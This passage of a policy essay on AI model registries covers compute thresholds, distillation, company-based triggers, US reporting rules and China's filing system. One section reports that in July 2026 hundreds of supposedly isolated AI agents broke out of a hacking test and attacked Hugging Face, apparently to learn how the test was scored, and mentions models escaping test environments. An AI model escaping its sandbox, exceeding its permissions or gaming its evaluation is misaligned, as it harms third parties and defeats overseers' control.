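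Outsiders disagree about whether GPT-4.5 exceeds the threshold. Epoch's table gives it 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates that two Chinese models used about 3 × 10^24 operations each and that GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times as many. That would put GPT-4.5 between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26, well above the threshold. OpenAI knows the actual figure and could file if required. But if it did not file, officials relying on public estimates could not show that it had broken the law.

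The number of qualifying models was bound to grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 81 by the end of 2028. Epoch counts each new training run once, so a law that counted every modified version separately would cover many more models. A registry could still handle 200 models, but most of them would no longer be at the frontier.

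### Why GPT-5 might have stayed off the register

A register that omitted the most capable model on the market would be worse than one with too many entries. This could happen if registration depended on training compute. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch judges that it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, even though its final training run probably used less compute.

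Developers pre-train a language model on a huge amount of text, then improve its behaviour in post-training, for example by rewarding it for solving mathematics problems. Most developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to train models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training by a factor of about ten without losing performance. A model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training might now need only $20 million and $2 million.

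OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks competition left it too little time for the necessary experiments. OpenAI instead chose a smaller model and improved it as much as possible. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, so GPT-5 may be an exception.

If GPT-4.5 used more than 10^26 operations and GPT-5 used fewer, the compute threshold would have made OpenAI register GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5. A threshold based on capabilities, as Hadfield and colleagues first suggested, would have covered both, but officials would have needed an agreed test to apply it.

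### Small models trained on large ones' answers

A developer can also train a small model on text from a larger one, a method called distillation. The small model picks up some of the larger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Whether it has to register may depend entirely on how the law defines its training compute.

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. This takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations by the 6 × N × D rule. The teacher then generates one trillion tokens of worked answers. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so this step adds about 10^24 operations. The company then trains a student model with 40 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's answers.

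| What the law counts | Total operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2.4 × 10^24 | No |
| The student's training and the teacher's writing | 3.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 1.23 × 10^26 | Yes |

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would use the last row. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose answers helped train V3. But Epoch notes that DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3, so if each model's total includes the other's, some operations count twice.

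Casper and colleagues make an exception for teacher models that anyone can download for free. Developers often can't find out how much compute went into someone else's open model, and its abilities are already available to everyone. To prevent abuse, regulators could still count a teacher that the student's developer had openly released within, say, the previous six months. In the example above, a company that downloaded another company's teacher would count only 3.4 × 10^24 operations and would not have to register the student under the compute test.

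If the teacher's training counted, a company that distilled twenty small models from one large teacher would have to register all twenty, even if some could do little more than summarise emails. The 2024 design's family rule would reduce the work if the small models belonged to their teacher's family, since the company could report most of them by name only.

#### Whether the high-risk clause would cover the student

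The student in the example also falls below the 2024 design's thresholds for tokens and parameters. Only the clause for high-risk fields, which applies from 10^23 operations, could still cover it. The student used 24 times that much compute, but many harmless models also exceed the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, only two models had passed 10^23 operations by 2017 and 32 by 2022. Epoch counted at least 324 by May 2025.

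The compute part of the clause therefore rules out very little. A general-purpose student model would not have trained mainly on biology or hacking, so it would have to register only if someone had demonstrated that it made one of the listed fields easier to enter. The same is true of the Chinese models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Moonshot Kimi K2, whose estimated compute was 30 times the lower threshold and about 3 per cent of the higher one.

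Ball and Ramakrishnan identify a serious problem with these triggers. If finding a dangerous ability would bring a model under regulation, its developer has a reason not to look. A developer that never tested its student for hacking could truthfully say that nobody had demonstrated the ability. To address this, a legislature could accept demonstrations by CAISI or independent researchers. It could also presume that a student has its teacher's dangerous abilities until the developer shows otherwise. This presumption would cover the most worrying small models without making the developers of 324 models run tests.

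### The dispute over compute thresholds

In 2024, Heim and Koessler called compute a "crude proxy" for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risk. Compute predicts how well a model fits its training data, which roughly predicts what the model can do. How much harm follows depends only partly on those capabilities. It also depends on criminals' ability to exploit the model and society's ability to defend itself.

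Heim and Koessler still considered training compute the best available filter. A company can estimate a model's compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. A compute threshold is also difficult to evade, because a developer using the same methods with less compute will generally get a weaker model. A developer could more easily lower a model's score on a particular test. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, and capability tests to decide which precautions to require.

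Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that existing thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No model then in use met the criteria in Biden's order, which Hooker took as a sign that its drafters were regulating based on a belief about future models instead of examining the harm done by current ones. She worked at Cohere, an AI developer that could face such rules. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* drew on her essay to ask policymakers for thresholds that change over time and clearer methods of counting compute.

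Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified some real challenges but had given too little attention to what a threshold is for. They would use a crude measure such as compute to trigger only light duties, and rely on better measures for heavier ones. On this reasoning, a registry is one of the best uses for a compute threshold, because if the threshold covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer only has to fill in a form.

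The reply is less convincing about models that the threshold misses, because officials may never learn enough about an unregistered model to realise that they should have examined it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, answered this worry by pointing out that the best language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, but GPT-5 later broke that pattern.

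#### What the newer methods changed

Some of Heim and Koessler's advice is also out of date. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later adjustments usually took about 1 per cent as much, though in one large case they took about 14 per cent. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20 per cent of the total, and many observers expected the share to rise. The 2024 design sensibly asks for both pre-training and post-training compute, since a registry that ignored post-training would miss the stage that seems to have given GPT-5 its advantage.

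Models such as OpenAI's o1 do better when they have more computing time to work on a question, so a model trained with less than 10^26 operations might match one trained with more. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could undermine the whole approach of setting thresholds by training computation. However, a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much computing per question. A threshold that also counted computing during use would be hard to apply, because the same model could fall below it for one customer and above it for another.

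*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that when progress came from ever larger pre-training runs, governments could track companies through their use of scarce chips and energy, and could roughly predict what a larger model would be able to do. If progress comes increasingly from other methods, a registry's compute figures will be less useful for forecasting capabilities and for deciding who must file. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists extra computing when a model is used, distillation and cheap fine-tuning as ways around compute thresholds.

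#### Moving the threshold

Most people on both sides want governments to revise the thresholds, but governments could reasonably raise or lower them. Heim and Koessler note that better methods let developers build capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. But as compute gets cheaper, smaller companies also cross them, which is a reason to raise them.

Lawmakers could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. In Epoch's central projection, 235 notable models exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, but only 11 models released that year use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. A relative threshold would keep the register short, but it would also exempt models as capable as those the government had worried about a few years earlier, just when more people could afford to build them.

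*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) says that any threshold should come with a way of updating it. Congress is badly placed to make updates every few months. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a common solution, in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency sets and revises the technical details. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Casper and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for compute and cost, because developers can trade one for the other. For example, developers who generate text by machine instead of paying people to write it spend less money but use much more compute.

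### Registering companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by basing coverage on the size of the company. In their sample law, a developer qualifies if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expected frontier regulation to concern five to ten American firms. OpenAI would qualify however much compute went into GPT-5, since Epoch estimates that the company spent about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025.

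One reason for this approach is that training compute is becoming hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the law should count compute used in a training run that crashed and had to restart, or on an experimental technique that achieved nothing. Some future models may keep learning while customers use them, so their training would never end. A registered model might also invent a more efficient design that its developer then uses to build a powerful model below the threshold. Legislators could answer each of these questions, but states might answer them differently, and developers would look for the most favourable reading.

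Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some of the most serious risks aren't tied to any single model. A foreign government might steal a company's secret training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage its safety systems. A company might also own a weaker model that contains secret information about biological weapons and a highly capable agent that does not. Officials would not learn from separate entries for the two models what could happen if someone used them together.

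They compare AI with banking, where products change constantly and one failure can spread through a whole firm. Drugs change more slowly, and reorganising the manufacturer does not make a finished pill more dangerous. A large AI company would therefore report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and on important decisions between reports. Nobody would have to decide whether an updated chatbot counted as a new model.

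Companies might try to stay below the limit by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat connected businesses as one, and that such tricks would be obvious in an industry with so few large firms. They accept that their approach might be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to small developers, though they think society would still need special rules for the largest firms.

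Research spending is also no easier to define than compute, and the sample law covers only work that aims at, or could foreseeably lead to, something like human-level reasoning. The company itself would judge whether a decision involved a "substantial capability gain", whereas officials could check a model's compute against a threshold. Hadfield's plan to require customers to use only registered models would not work if the register listed only companies.

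Most of these problems disappear if the law uses company size to decide who must file but still requires each company to list its models. Officials would then receive an entry for GPT-5 regardless of its compute. They would also need a separate rule for smaller developers, such as the 2024 clause on high-risk fields. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a mixed trigger could be a sensible intermediate step. New York's law has one, combining compute with revenue. A 2026 Lawfare essay also takes a company-based approach, describing an industry body whose legally binding rules would apply to all frontier developers. Someone would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

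### When the duty should begin

A company-based rule also has the advantage that it can apply long before a company releases a model. The 2024 design starts the duty to register only when members of the public get access. McKernon and colleagues reasoned that a release greatly increases the potential for harm, since a far wider range of people can then find ways to misuse the model that its developer never expected.

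In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. McKernon and colleagues had in mind harm from members of the public misusing models, but this attack involved no such misuse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited several recent cases in 2026 of internally used models escaping their developers' test environments, and called the risk of losing control of such models real.

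The break-in is evidence against the 2024 design, and for earlier registration, only if some of the models the agents used were unreleased. Officials would have had no record of those models under the 2024 design. If OpenAI had already released all the models the agents used, it would have registered them before the attack, and a duty to register earlier would have added nothing.

Even then, a registry entry would not have stopped the agents, but it might have helped officials find out who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. With a list of capable models under test and an emergency contact for each, officials could have called every developer on the day of the disclosure and asked them to check their systems.

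The table compares the points at which a duty could begin.

| Starting point | What the developer could report | What officials would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Contacts, planned compute, security measures | What the finished model can do |
| Internal use | Compute so far, early test results | Theft or accidents during training |
| Public release | A full description | Anything that happened inside the company beforehand |

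Requiring companies to register a model at the start of training would give the longest warning. Companies plan expensive runs carefully, so they could supply a reasonable estimate of compute, and Heim and Koessler add that they could have stronger security in place before there was a model to steal. But a developer might register many models that it later abandoned. A model could also be below the threshold when training starts and cross it months later through extra post-training.

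Internal use is a better point at which to learn what a model can do, but the law would have to define it carefully. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, and a company might argue that testing a model is different from using it. The duty to register could begin when a model first acts through other software, whether for work or in a test. This would include a hacking exercise but not an ordinary set of written questions.

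Staged filing would remove the need to choose just one of these points. For example, a company might begin training a model in January, give it to its own engineers in April and release it in October. The company could file a one-page notice in January, add test results in April and complete the entry in October. Under the 2024 design, officials might hear nothing until October, after the company had used the model for six months.

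The extra filings would be worthwhile if capable models often spend months in internal use, or if a large share of serious incidents involve models that nobody outside the company can buy. The October filing would be enough if developers usually release models within a few weeks and most incidents happen after release. It would also help to know how closely companies' January estimates match the final compute, and how many registered runs never produce a usable model. A registry that began only at release could not supply most of this evidence because it would have no record of unreleased models. A legislature could require the early notices for two years, then compare them with the incident reports before deciding whether to keep the requirement.

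## Whether confidential filings tell a government enough

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on large AI models they were still planning or training. The requirement lasted little more than a year, but it is the best evidence of what officials might learn from confidential filings.

### What Washington asked for

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were building or planning the most powerful models. According to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), BIS wanted to learn about some of AI companies' most sensitive projects. It had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

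In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the reporting regular. Under its draft rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), a US company would email the agency every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover:

- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from attack
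- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response
- anything else that affected safety, reliability or national security

BIS wanted to know, for example, whether tests had shown that a model could help terrorists obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

Owners would also have had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. BIS would therefore have known about any US company with the hardware to train a qualifying model that quickly, even if the company reported no plans to do so.

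The early warning had a gap, however. Suppose a company filed on 15 April with nothing planned, decided in May to train a large model, and began in June. Its next notice would be due on 15 July, and by then it could have finished training without BIS having asked any questions. Companies usually plan their largest runs further ahead than that, so the gap would matter most for a developer that started training soon after deciding to.

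The draft rule required companies to notify the government but did not create a registry. A company with no further large training runs or new computing clusters to report could stop filing after seven more quarters, even if customers were still using its model. Foreign companies training models abroad did not have to report, whereas Hadfield's registry would cover them if they wanted to sell in the country.

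### What the companies objected to

Companies mostly objected to the timetable and the security arrangements. CCIA, a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) for reports once or twice a year and for 60 days to answer questions. It said quarterly reports would force BIS to review large amounts of information quickly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports because engineers, testers, lawyers and business forecasters would all have to contribute.

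BIS had estimated that the work would take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each if there were 15. That is the lowest possible average, not the maximum, as the Chamber called it, because fewer companies would each have a larger share. Both associations also thought the total was too low. But even ten times as much work would take each of the 15 companies about 3,300 hours, the work of fewer than two full-time employees. That is a small cost for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler priced at about $70 million.

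The leading AI companies that commented did not oppose compulsory reporting, according to Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. Anthropic wanted to report twice a year and have more time to answer. OpenAI asked BIS to use the information only to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. That limit would make it hard for officials to use the filings to enforce export controls or design new regulation, which are among the main reasons McKernon and colleagues give for having a registry.

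The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, thought BIS was asking for too little. It wanted companies to disclose unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it. Under the draft rule, a company that found a worrying ability the day after its April notice might not have reported it until July or later.

### Whether officials used the answers

The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (October 2024) announced that developers had reported the results of their red-team tests, their training plans and their large computing clusters. Officials could not have relied on published sources for most of this, particularly the training plans. That supports Hadfield's claim that developers know important things the government does not.

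There is much less public evidence about whether the information was useful. The announcement names no companies and describes no decision that officials based on their answers. The clearest follow-up was the quarterly rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) said followed a "pilot survey". Officials may have used the answers in ways they could not discuss, such as choosing which models to test. But when the filings and their uses are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the filings were worth collecting. This leaves unanswered Guha and colleagues' concern about registries that do not inform any particular decision.

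Comments from SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, hint at what BIS had asked. Its *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55 Establishing Reporting Requirements* (2024) urged the agency to keep revising its list of standard tests, and to ask less about whether a company would "pause" development and more about whether it had the right safeguards. It also asked that companies be able to explain their answers, because many safeguards work partly in the model and partly in the products built on it. If the survey's questions did not fit how companies worked, another round might have produced better ones. Bullock thought officials would learn what to ask by collecting and interpreting the answers.

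The US government had little time to learn from confidential filings. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). BIS had drafted its rule to carry out that order, although its legal power to collect the information came from the 1950 Defense Production Act.

### Testing models instead

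Meanwhile, the government had found another way to learn about new models. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. THE Journal's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for AI, Cloud Providers* (2024) reports that the institute would get access to the companies' new models before and after release. By October the institute had completed its first pre-release test.

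Officials who test a model can see what it does instead of relying on the developer's description. But developers decide whether to sign an agreement that allows testing, and officials can test only the models they know about.

President Trump extended this approach on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose those partners, so that banks or utilities, for example, have time to repair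 their software before criminals can use the model.

By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A registration that takes effect on filing is none of these, so the order does not rule out a mandatory registry, although it does not create one.

Access to a model would let officials study its hacking ability closely, but they might not know how securely the developer stored its weights, how much compute the developer had used, or whether it was already training a larger model. A model that was good at designing biological weapons but poor at hacking might not qualify for the framework.

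The table compares the framework with the BIS proposal and the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed.

| | BIS proposal (2024) | Framework under the 2026 order | Model registry (2024 design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes | No | Yes |
| When officials hear | Up to six months before a large training run | During development, if the developer chooses | Before the public gets access |
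| What they receive | Plans, test results, security measures, cluster details | Access to the model | A full description, including test results and security measures |
| What they may miss | Foreign developers, and smaller but capable models | Developers that stay out, and dangers other than hacking | Models that a company uses only internally |

#### How voluntary the framework is

Developers came under pressure to cooperate with the government in the summer of 2026. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, out of public use. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it told officials who the partners were. The company had already shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities.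 Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release.

Even without a registry, officials can apparently get a lot of information from companies that fear the alternative, but they first need to know which company to approach. According to the think tank, the process that led to the June order began when Anthropic announced in April that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. If Anthropic had kept quiet, officials might have found out much later.

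Had the BIS rule been in force, it would have covered Mythos if training the model took more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic would then have had to report the training run and, when BIS asked, the results of its hacking tests. The main benefit of compulsory reporting is that it also applies to a company that has found something worrying and would prefer not to announce it.

### How officials could check an entry

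Such a company could still leave the worrying result out of its filing. BIS proposed to return incomplete answers and give the company 14 days to correct them, but a complete answer can be false. The Defense Production Act lets officials inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. However, the draft rule did not provide for routine inspections, so officials would have needed some other reason to suspect a false answer.

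Training compute is the easiest entry to check, if everyone counts it the same way. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. BIS counted this as two operations, following industry practice. A developer that counted it as one could report a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations as 8 × 10^25 and appear to fall below the threshold. SIIA and CCIA asked BIS to draw on measurement principles proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

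Officials could also compare a company's training reports with the capacity of its computing clusters. A cluster with a maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that for 90 days, performs about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If its owner reported no large training run in that time, officials could ask what the cluster had been doing. The owner might have an innocent explanation, since companies use the same chips for small experiments and for serving customers. The comparison gives officials an upper limit on how much training the company could have done, but it does not prove that anyone lied.

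To check test results, officials need access to the model. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 12 of 40 hacking problems, and CAISI's staff get it to solve 30. The developer may have tested the model carelessly or hidden what it found, but either way officials would know not to rely on the filing. A registry and a testing programme would therefore work better together than either would alone. Officials could use the registry to see which models exist and what their developers claim, and CAISI could rerun a sample of the tests. If developers also filed results on individual questions, as McKernon and colleagues request, testers could see exactly where their own results differed.

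If CAISI only reran the tests a developer reported, it would miss any that the developer had not run or had left out of its filing, so it would also have to run tests of its own choosing. SIIA warned that developers could game the standard tests, and that research on testing for dangerous abilities was still at an early stage.

Security measures are harder to check from a distance. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that the government would need its own team of cybersecurity experts or outside auditors. They cite the federal programme for dangerous pathogens, in which officials confirm laboratories' filings through inspections and check the backgrounds of key staff. Inspecting 15 AI developers once a year would be feasible, but much more burdensome than the simple filing they propose.

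Since 2024 there has been some progress on the rules for counting compute, including the accounting principles that Casper and colleagues proposed in 2025. Common rules make honest filings easier to compare, but officials would still need access to models, records and hardware to detect dishonest ones.

### A public list with sealed details

The BIS filings would have been almost entirely secret. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. The trade associations also wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records.

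McKernon and colleagues would also keep filings secret, but would add a public page where anyone could look up whether a developer had registered a particular model. Only approved officials could see the rest of the entry. Business customers would need the page to obey the ban on unregistered models. The developer could also display a digital certificate, like the one behind the padlock symbol in a web browser.

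One reason for secrecy is to protect trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues also worry that developers who could see their rivals' progress might race to catch up and neglect safety, and that criminals might learn from test results how to misuse a model. They add that a confidential registry would be easier to set up, partly because it would attract less public scrutiny.

Less public scrutiny is a doubtful advantage, since journalists and researchers who could see the filings might notice if officials ignored them or favoured particular companies. The Center for American Progress makes a similar complaint about the 2026 framework, which the administration declined to publish. The center warns that a president could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election. A plain registry would be harder to abuse in this way, because officials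 would not decide who gets access to a model, but the public would still have to trust them to act on the filings.

Lawmakers could make more of each entry public without revealing much that is sensitive. US drug regulators publish basic information about medicines but keep confidential trial data sealed. The European chemical register shows how a substance is classified and labelled but not its full composition. An AI registry could publish the developer's name, the release date, whether the weights are open, and whether the developer had tested for biological, chemical and hacking abilities, but keep the test results sealed. Outsiders could then see whether a company had released a model without testing it for biological dangers, while a criminal would learn little about how to exploit it.

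Combined figures would need more care, because so few companies would file. If the government published the total compute used by two registered developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. If the law required registration during training, a public list could also reveal unannounced models. Officials could avoid this by listing a model only after its developer released it.

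### What a thief could learn

McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of US personnel records only as an argument against collecting detailed information about hardware, but an opponent could cite it against the whole registry.

BIS asked companies to send their quarterly notices to a government email address. SIIA did not think email was suitable for sensitive information about AI models. It pointed out that encrypting an attachment gives little protection if the company emails the password separately and an intruder can read the inbox. It suggested a secure website like the one run by the federal cybersecurity agency, with the filings kept in an isolated system that few people could enter and that made data hard to copy.

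The registry would not hold any weights, so a thief would probably find the descriptions of security measures most useful. A foreign intelligence service that read how ten companies protect their weights would know which one to attack first. Test results could also help criminals get around a model's safeguards. The 2024 design excludes data centre addresses as too sensitive, but it includes security measures and test results, which could be at least as valuable to a thief.

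Supporters can reply that other regulators hold comparable secrets. Nuclear power plants give the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission their security plans, including their defences against hackers. The Food and Drug Administration keeps confidential data from drug trials. The International Atomic Energy Agency records the quantities and locations of nuclear material around the world. These examples show that governments often consider such records worth the risk, though not that the records are safe. But those regulators need the information for specific tasks, such as approving a drug or checking that nobody has diverted uranium to a weapon. Even a small risk of theft is harder to justify if officials have no definite use for a registry entry.

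An AI registry would at least be much easier to isolate than a personnel database, because it might hold a few dozen entries used by a small staff, while the personnel office had millions of records. Officials could keep contact details on an ordinary system and store test results and security measures on a classified one. The 2026 framework already relies on the government to keep its own tests of models' hacking abilities secret. A company that lets officials use an unreleased model would have little reason to doubt that they could protect a description of it. But the framework is voluntary, and a compulsory registry would also cover companies that distrust the government.

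The law could let officials read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices without taking copies. A thief who broke into the registry would then find only a note that the documents existed. But officials would take longer to reach the documents in an emergency, and they would depend on the developer to keep the originals unchanged.

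## How registration works in China and the European Union

China has required companies to file details of some algorithms since March 2022, and the European Union has required developers to notify it of their largest AI models since August 2025. Both systems differ from the registry that Hadfield and McKernon proposed. Chinese officials mainly want to control what the public reads and hears. The EU runs a public database that leaves out frontier models, and it separately collects confidential notices about the largest of them. But both have had to deal with problems that are still hypothetical for the American proposals, such as what a developer may do while officials review its filing.

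### China's first algorithm filings

In 2021 China announced rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses the next video in a feed or puts search results in order. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules, lists five kinds of algorithm that the rules cover: those that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter searches and assign work. A company has to file only if its algorithm has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means it could sway what many people think or bring them together to act.

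The filing goes to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, translates the central provision. Within ten working days of starting the service, the company must give its name, the form of the service, the field it works in, the type of algorithm, a report assessing its own algorithm, and the text it proposes to make public. Because the filing is due after the service has started, this is formally a registration rather than a licence.

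The CAC released the first thirty filings in August 2022, including some from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. In their Carnegie Endowment study, *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) found almost nothing useful in them. Most were a single page with six short answers. The social network Weibo described its list of trending searches only in general terms, as the sum of search, discussion and sharing popularity, multiplied by a coefficient for interaction.

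Sheehan and Du learned more from the user manual, which companies could download from the registry's website. Its screenshots showed that officials received much information they did not publish. A company had to name every dataset used to train the model, whether open-source or its own, and say where the data came from. It also had to state whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload its security self-assessment as a separate file. Sheehan and Du concluded that the rules did not give officials the source code, although some observers had assumed they did.

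McKernon and colleagues also list the provenance of training data in their registry, although their detailed recommendation would not require data sources at first. The Chinese form shows that a government can ask for this information, but it is weak evidence that American companies would provide it. Chinese companies have much less room to resist a regulator, and a screenshot of an empty form does not show how fully anyone filled it in.

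Sheehan and Du also doubted that CAC officials could understand everything they received. They cited a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff resorted to "a mix of metaphors and simplified language" to explain their work. Still, they thought the registry was a start, because even a sparse record would show officials what they didn't know, and they could then demand more. China's early internet controls had also looked clumsy, and many people had called them futile, before officials learned enough to tighten them.

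Hadfield makes much the same argument for an American registry, but with very different aims. Later events in China bear out the prediction, and they will not reassure anyone who fears that registration leads to licensing.

### How a chatbot gets its filing number

In January 2023, China extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", software that generates text, voices, images or video. Both the company that offers such a service and the company that supplies the technology must file. Baidu has therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its public app and website and once for the version it sells to businesses.

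China's rules for generative AI services followed in August 2023. Article 17 required providers of services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the rules for recommendation software. A lawyer reading only the text would have expected the same simple form used for recommendation software, due after launch.

According to Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, officials instead built a second and much harder procedure beside the first. It went roughly like this:

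1. The company completes the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality.
2. If the public can use the service, the company also submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It creates test accounts so that the provincial office of the CAC can try the model before launch.
4. Officials, or outside agencies working for them, test the model. If they dislike its answers, the company adjusts it and they test it again.
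5. Once they are satisfied, the CAC accepts the filing and adds the service to a published list.

The lawyers disagreed about whether companies began the second procedure themselves or waited for the CAC to ask, and about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only passed the papers to Beijing. The procedure also kept changing, so one company's experience in the spring might not have matched another's in the summer.

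#### Whether release has to wait

Bit Wise points out that two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy reached opposite conclusions about whether registration in China works like licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

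The interviews support Sheehan on public chatbots. Officials tested those models before launch and could keep them offline. Zhang's description fits a lighter track, which the CAC now describes in its notices. Under it, a company that builds an application on someone else's filed model through an API only has to register the application with the local office.

The Chinese terms mean almost the opposite of what they mean in American usage. A "filing" (*bei'an*) is the heavy procedure for a model that serves the public, and a "registration" (*dengji*) is the light one for applications that use such a model. An American legislator who hears that China makes companies file their chatbots will underestimate the procedure.

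A company that does not satisfy officials does not formally fail, but changes its model and tries again, possibly for a long time. The CAC publishes only the successes. In May 2024 the Chinese technology site 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45 per cent had completed the filing. This share is not a pass rate, because 60 of the models came from academic institutions, some of which may never have wanted to put them online.

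Later evidence suggests that officials still review the filings closely, though faster. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) summarises a February 2026 press conference by Beijing city officials, who had introduced one-to-one guidance for companies. By then, 216 models from the city had completed the process. The average filing time had fallen to two months, which would be hard to explain if filings took effect on receipt.

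China's experience should worry American supporters of a registry. Chinese officials turned a duty to file after launch into something close to a licence by refusing filings they did not like, with hardly any change to the wording of the duty. American officials would have less freedom to do this, since a company could sue them. Still, the Chinese case strengthens the argument for writing into the law that a filing takes effect when the registry receives it.

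### What China counts and what it enforces

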